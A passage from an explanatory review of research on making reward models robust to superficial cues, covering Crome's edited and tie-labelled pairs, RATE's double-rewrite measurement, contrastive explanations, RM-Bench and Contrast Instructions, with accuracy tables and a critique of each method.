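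The edits only roughly isolate a quality. In one example, a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming. To damage the accuracy of a good answer, Gemini wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", but it also added that warming has one major cause. To damage clarity, it removed the explanation that the gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. To damage the format, it turned the table into plain text. Formatting is often an irrelevant clue to quality, but it mattered here because the user had asked for a table.

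For the pairs without a winner, Srivastava and colleagues mostly avoided editing. They took two answers to one question, placed both under an unrelated question and labelled the result a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so a model that still prefers one of them must be responding to something other than relevance. The loss for a tie is the average of the ordinary losses with each answer in turn as the winner, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign in the total loss, which would reward large differences and is presumably a slip.)

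The clues that the classifier test finds work without the prompt, so they remain when the question changes, and the tie penalises a reward model for relying on them. But a reward model could satisfy every label by checking relevance first and then rewarding bullet points only in relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues describe what the ties teach in much the same terms, so experiments are needed to test whether the model also relies less on these clues when answers are relevant.

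They compared Crome with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. RRM and Crome used similar amounts of data. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses on 2,985 prompts about chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench repeats those comparisons after changes that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrases, typos or extra quotation marks. Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild reWordBench because its creators had not released it. These are the accuracies for two types of reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. One type takes both responses together and picks the better one, and the other scores each response separately.

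| Form and training | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both, UltraFeedback only | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Reads both, RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Reads both, Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Scores separately, UltraFeedback only | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scores separately, RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scores separately, Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome did slightly worse on UltraFeedback and better everywhere else, as expected if it had stopped using clues that work only in UltraFeedback. The RewardBench figures are averages of three training runs with similar results. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. On the hardest chat questions, Crome scored 1.3 points higher than RRM when the model read both responses together, but 3.3 points lower when it scored them separately. Superficial changes to the text lowered the score of even the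 best model in the table by 15 points.

Crome's success depended partly on its editor. When Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini as the editor, Crome's lead over RRM for the model that reads both responses fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. That seems fair, but using the better editor added about as much to the lead as the method itself did.

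Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties made by editing. In one version, Gemini paraphrased an answer, and the paraphrase was labelled a tie with the original. In another, Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred one in substance but kept the rejected answer's style. Adding any kind of tie did better than using quality edits alone. The unrelated-question ties gave the best score on RewardBench, while the rewritten answers gave the best score on reWordBench, the test aimed most directly at irrelevant features. They favour the unrelated questions because a rewrite can accidentally change the substance, which would make the tie label false.

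Crome's filter can raise the share of false labels. It keeps an edited pair only if a reward model trained on the original data gives the labelled winner a probability below 0.8. This saves effort on pairs that are already easy, but a decent model will also give low probabilities to falsely labelled winners, so the filter keeps those pairs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are false, and the filter removes 60% of the correctly labelled pairs and none of the false ones. The share of false labels then rises from 5% to about 12%. The paper mentions further checks, such as automatic scores for fluency, but a fluent edit can still have the wrong label.

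Srivastava and colleagues tested the reward models by having them choose among several answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. On harmful requests, 39.4% of Crome's choices complied, compared with 41.7% of RRM's. With only two answers to choose from, Crome's rate was 32.2%. Giving any of the three reward models more answers to choose from made the selected answers more harmful.

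### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a text, such as its length, while canceling out the unintended changes that even a careful rewriter makes. These changes distort the simpler method of having a language model change the attribute and then subtracting one score from the other. For example, GPT-4o also corrects typos without being asked, so the difference in scores includes the effect of better spelling.

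Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time to restore its original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see…") | No | No | −5.6 |
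| Second rewrite ("It was great to see…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model penalizes vowels. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives the correct result, −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

The general argument needs two assumptions. Suppose the score is $a(w) + b(s)$, where $w$ is the attribute under study and $s$ covers everything else that a rewrite may disturb. Let $s_0$ be the original's side features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ those of the two rewrites. For a text that starts with the attribute ($w=1$), the two estimates are

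$$\text{one rewrite: } a(1) - a(0) + b(s_0) - b(s_1) \qquad \text{two rewrites: } a(1) - a(0) + b(s_2) - b(s_1)$$

If the rewriter has the same side effects in both directions, $b(s_2)$ and $b(s_1)$ are equal on average and cancel. They do not cancel if, for example, GPT-4o adds headings when it makes an answer more helpful but leaves them in place when it makes the answer less helpful. Cancellation also fails if the attribute and the side features interact, for example if the reward model penalizes typos only in long answers.

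As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the estimate from one rewrite moved away from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. They then studied several leading reward models, and found a much larger bias towards length when they compared the average scores of long and short responses than when they used two rewrites. Some of the reported preference for length may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

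RATE measures reward models rather than training them, but the same trick could produce cleaner preference pairs. An editor would damage a good answer and then repair the damage. The repaired version would be preferred and the damaged one rejected, so both would carry the editor's traces. The repair is difficult because an editor that changed 1969 to 1968 has to restore the right year. If it can see the original, it may copy it, leaving traces only in the damaged version. Srivastava and colleagues propose a related method, labeling a repaired answer as a tie with the original, which would directly teach a reward model to ignore the editor's traces.

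### Small changes as a test

Edits can also show what a trained reward model responds to. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a pair that the model has ranked. For each of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o makes the higher-ranked response worse and the lower-ranked one better. To keep the changes small, it first picks out the words relevant to the attribute and then edits around them.

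The method compares each edited response with the other response from the original pair. In an example about school exams, making the winning advice vague lowered its score but left it ahead, while adding encouragement to cheat made it lose. The share of pairs in which changing an attribute reverses the preference shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute. But the method rewrites each response only once, so some reversals could come from GPT-4o's polish rather than the attribute. Reber and colleagues set out to remove this bias.

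RM-Bench separates substance from style more directly. Every correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. A reward model has to prefer the correct answer in all nine combinations of styles. Only the chat pairs are made by inserting errors into a good answer. The mathematics and code questions pair right and wrong samples from GPT-4o, and the safety questions pair refusals with compliant answers. The table shows accuracy for three of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024.

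| Model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the highest overall average, yet its accuracy fell below chance when style favoured the wrong answer, and was 28.4% on mathematics in that condition. SOLAR, a chat model used as a scorer, had the opposite bias and did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A model that ignores style should score about the same in all three columns, so a high score in the last column is not enough to show that it does.

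Shen and colleagues' test, Contrast Instructions, removes style as a clue by pairing similar questions that need different answers. For example, one question asks for the primary colours in the subtractive colour model (cyan, magenta, and yellow), and the other asks for those in the additive model (red, green, and blue). The test uses unedited responses, and each is right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so a classifier that can't see the prompt must score 50% across both.

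Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose the right response 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. Further training on pairs of this kind raised the models' accuracy to 64.2%. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so a standard test would hardly have shown the change.

Shen and colleagues trained one LLaMA-7B chatbot with the ordinary reward model and another with the improved one, using questions from Stack Exchange. Human raters scored the second chatbot's answers higher for usefulness (57.8% against 50.9%) but only slightly higher for factual accuracy (50.0% against 49.1%). Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on RM-Bench and the performance of models trained with them, compared with only 0.21 for RewardBench. However, the RM-Bench correlation comes from only four reward models and falls just short of the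 usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).
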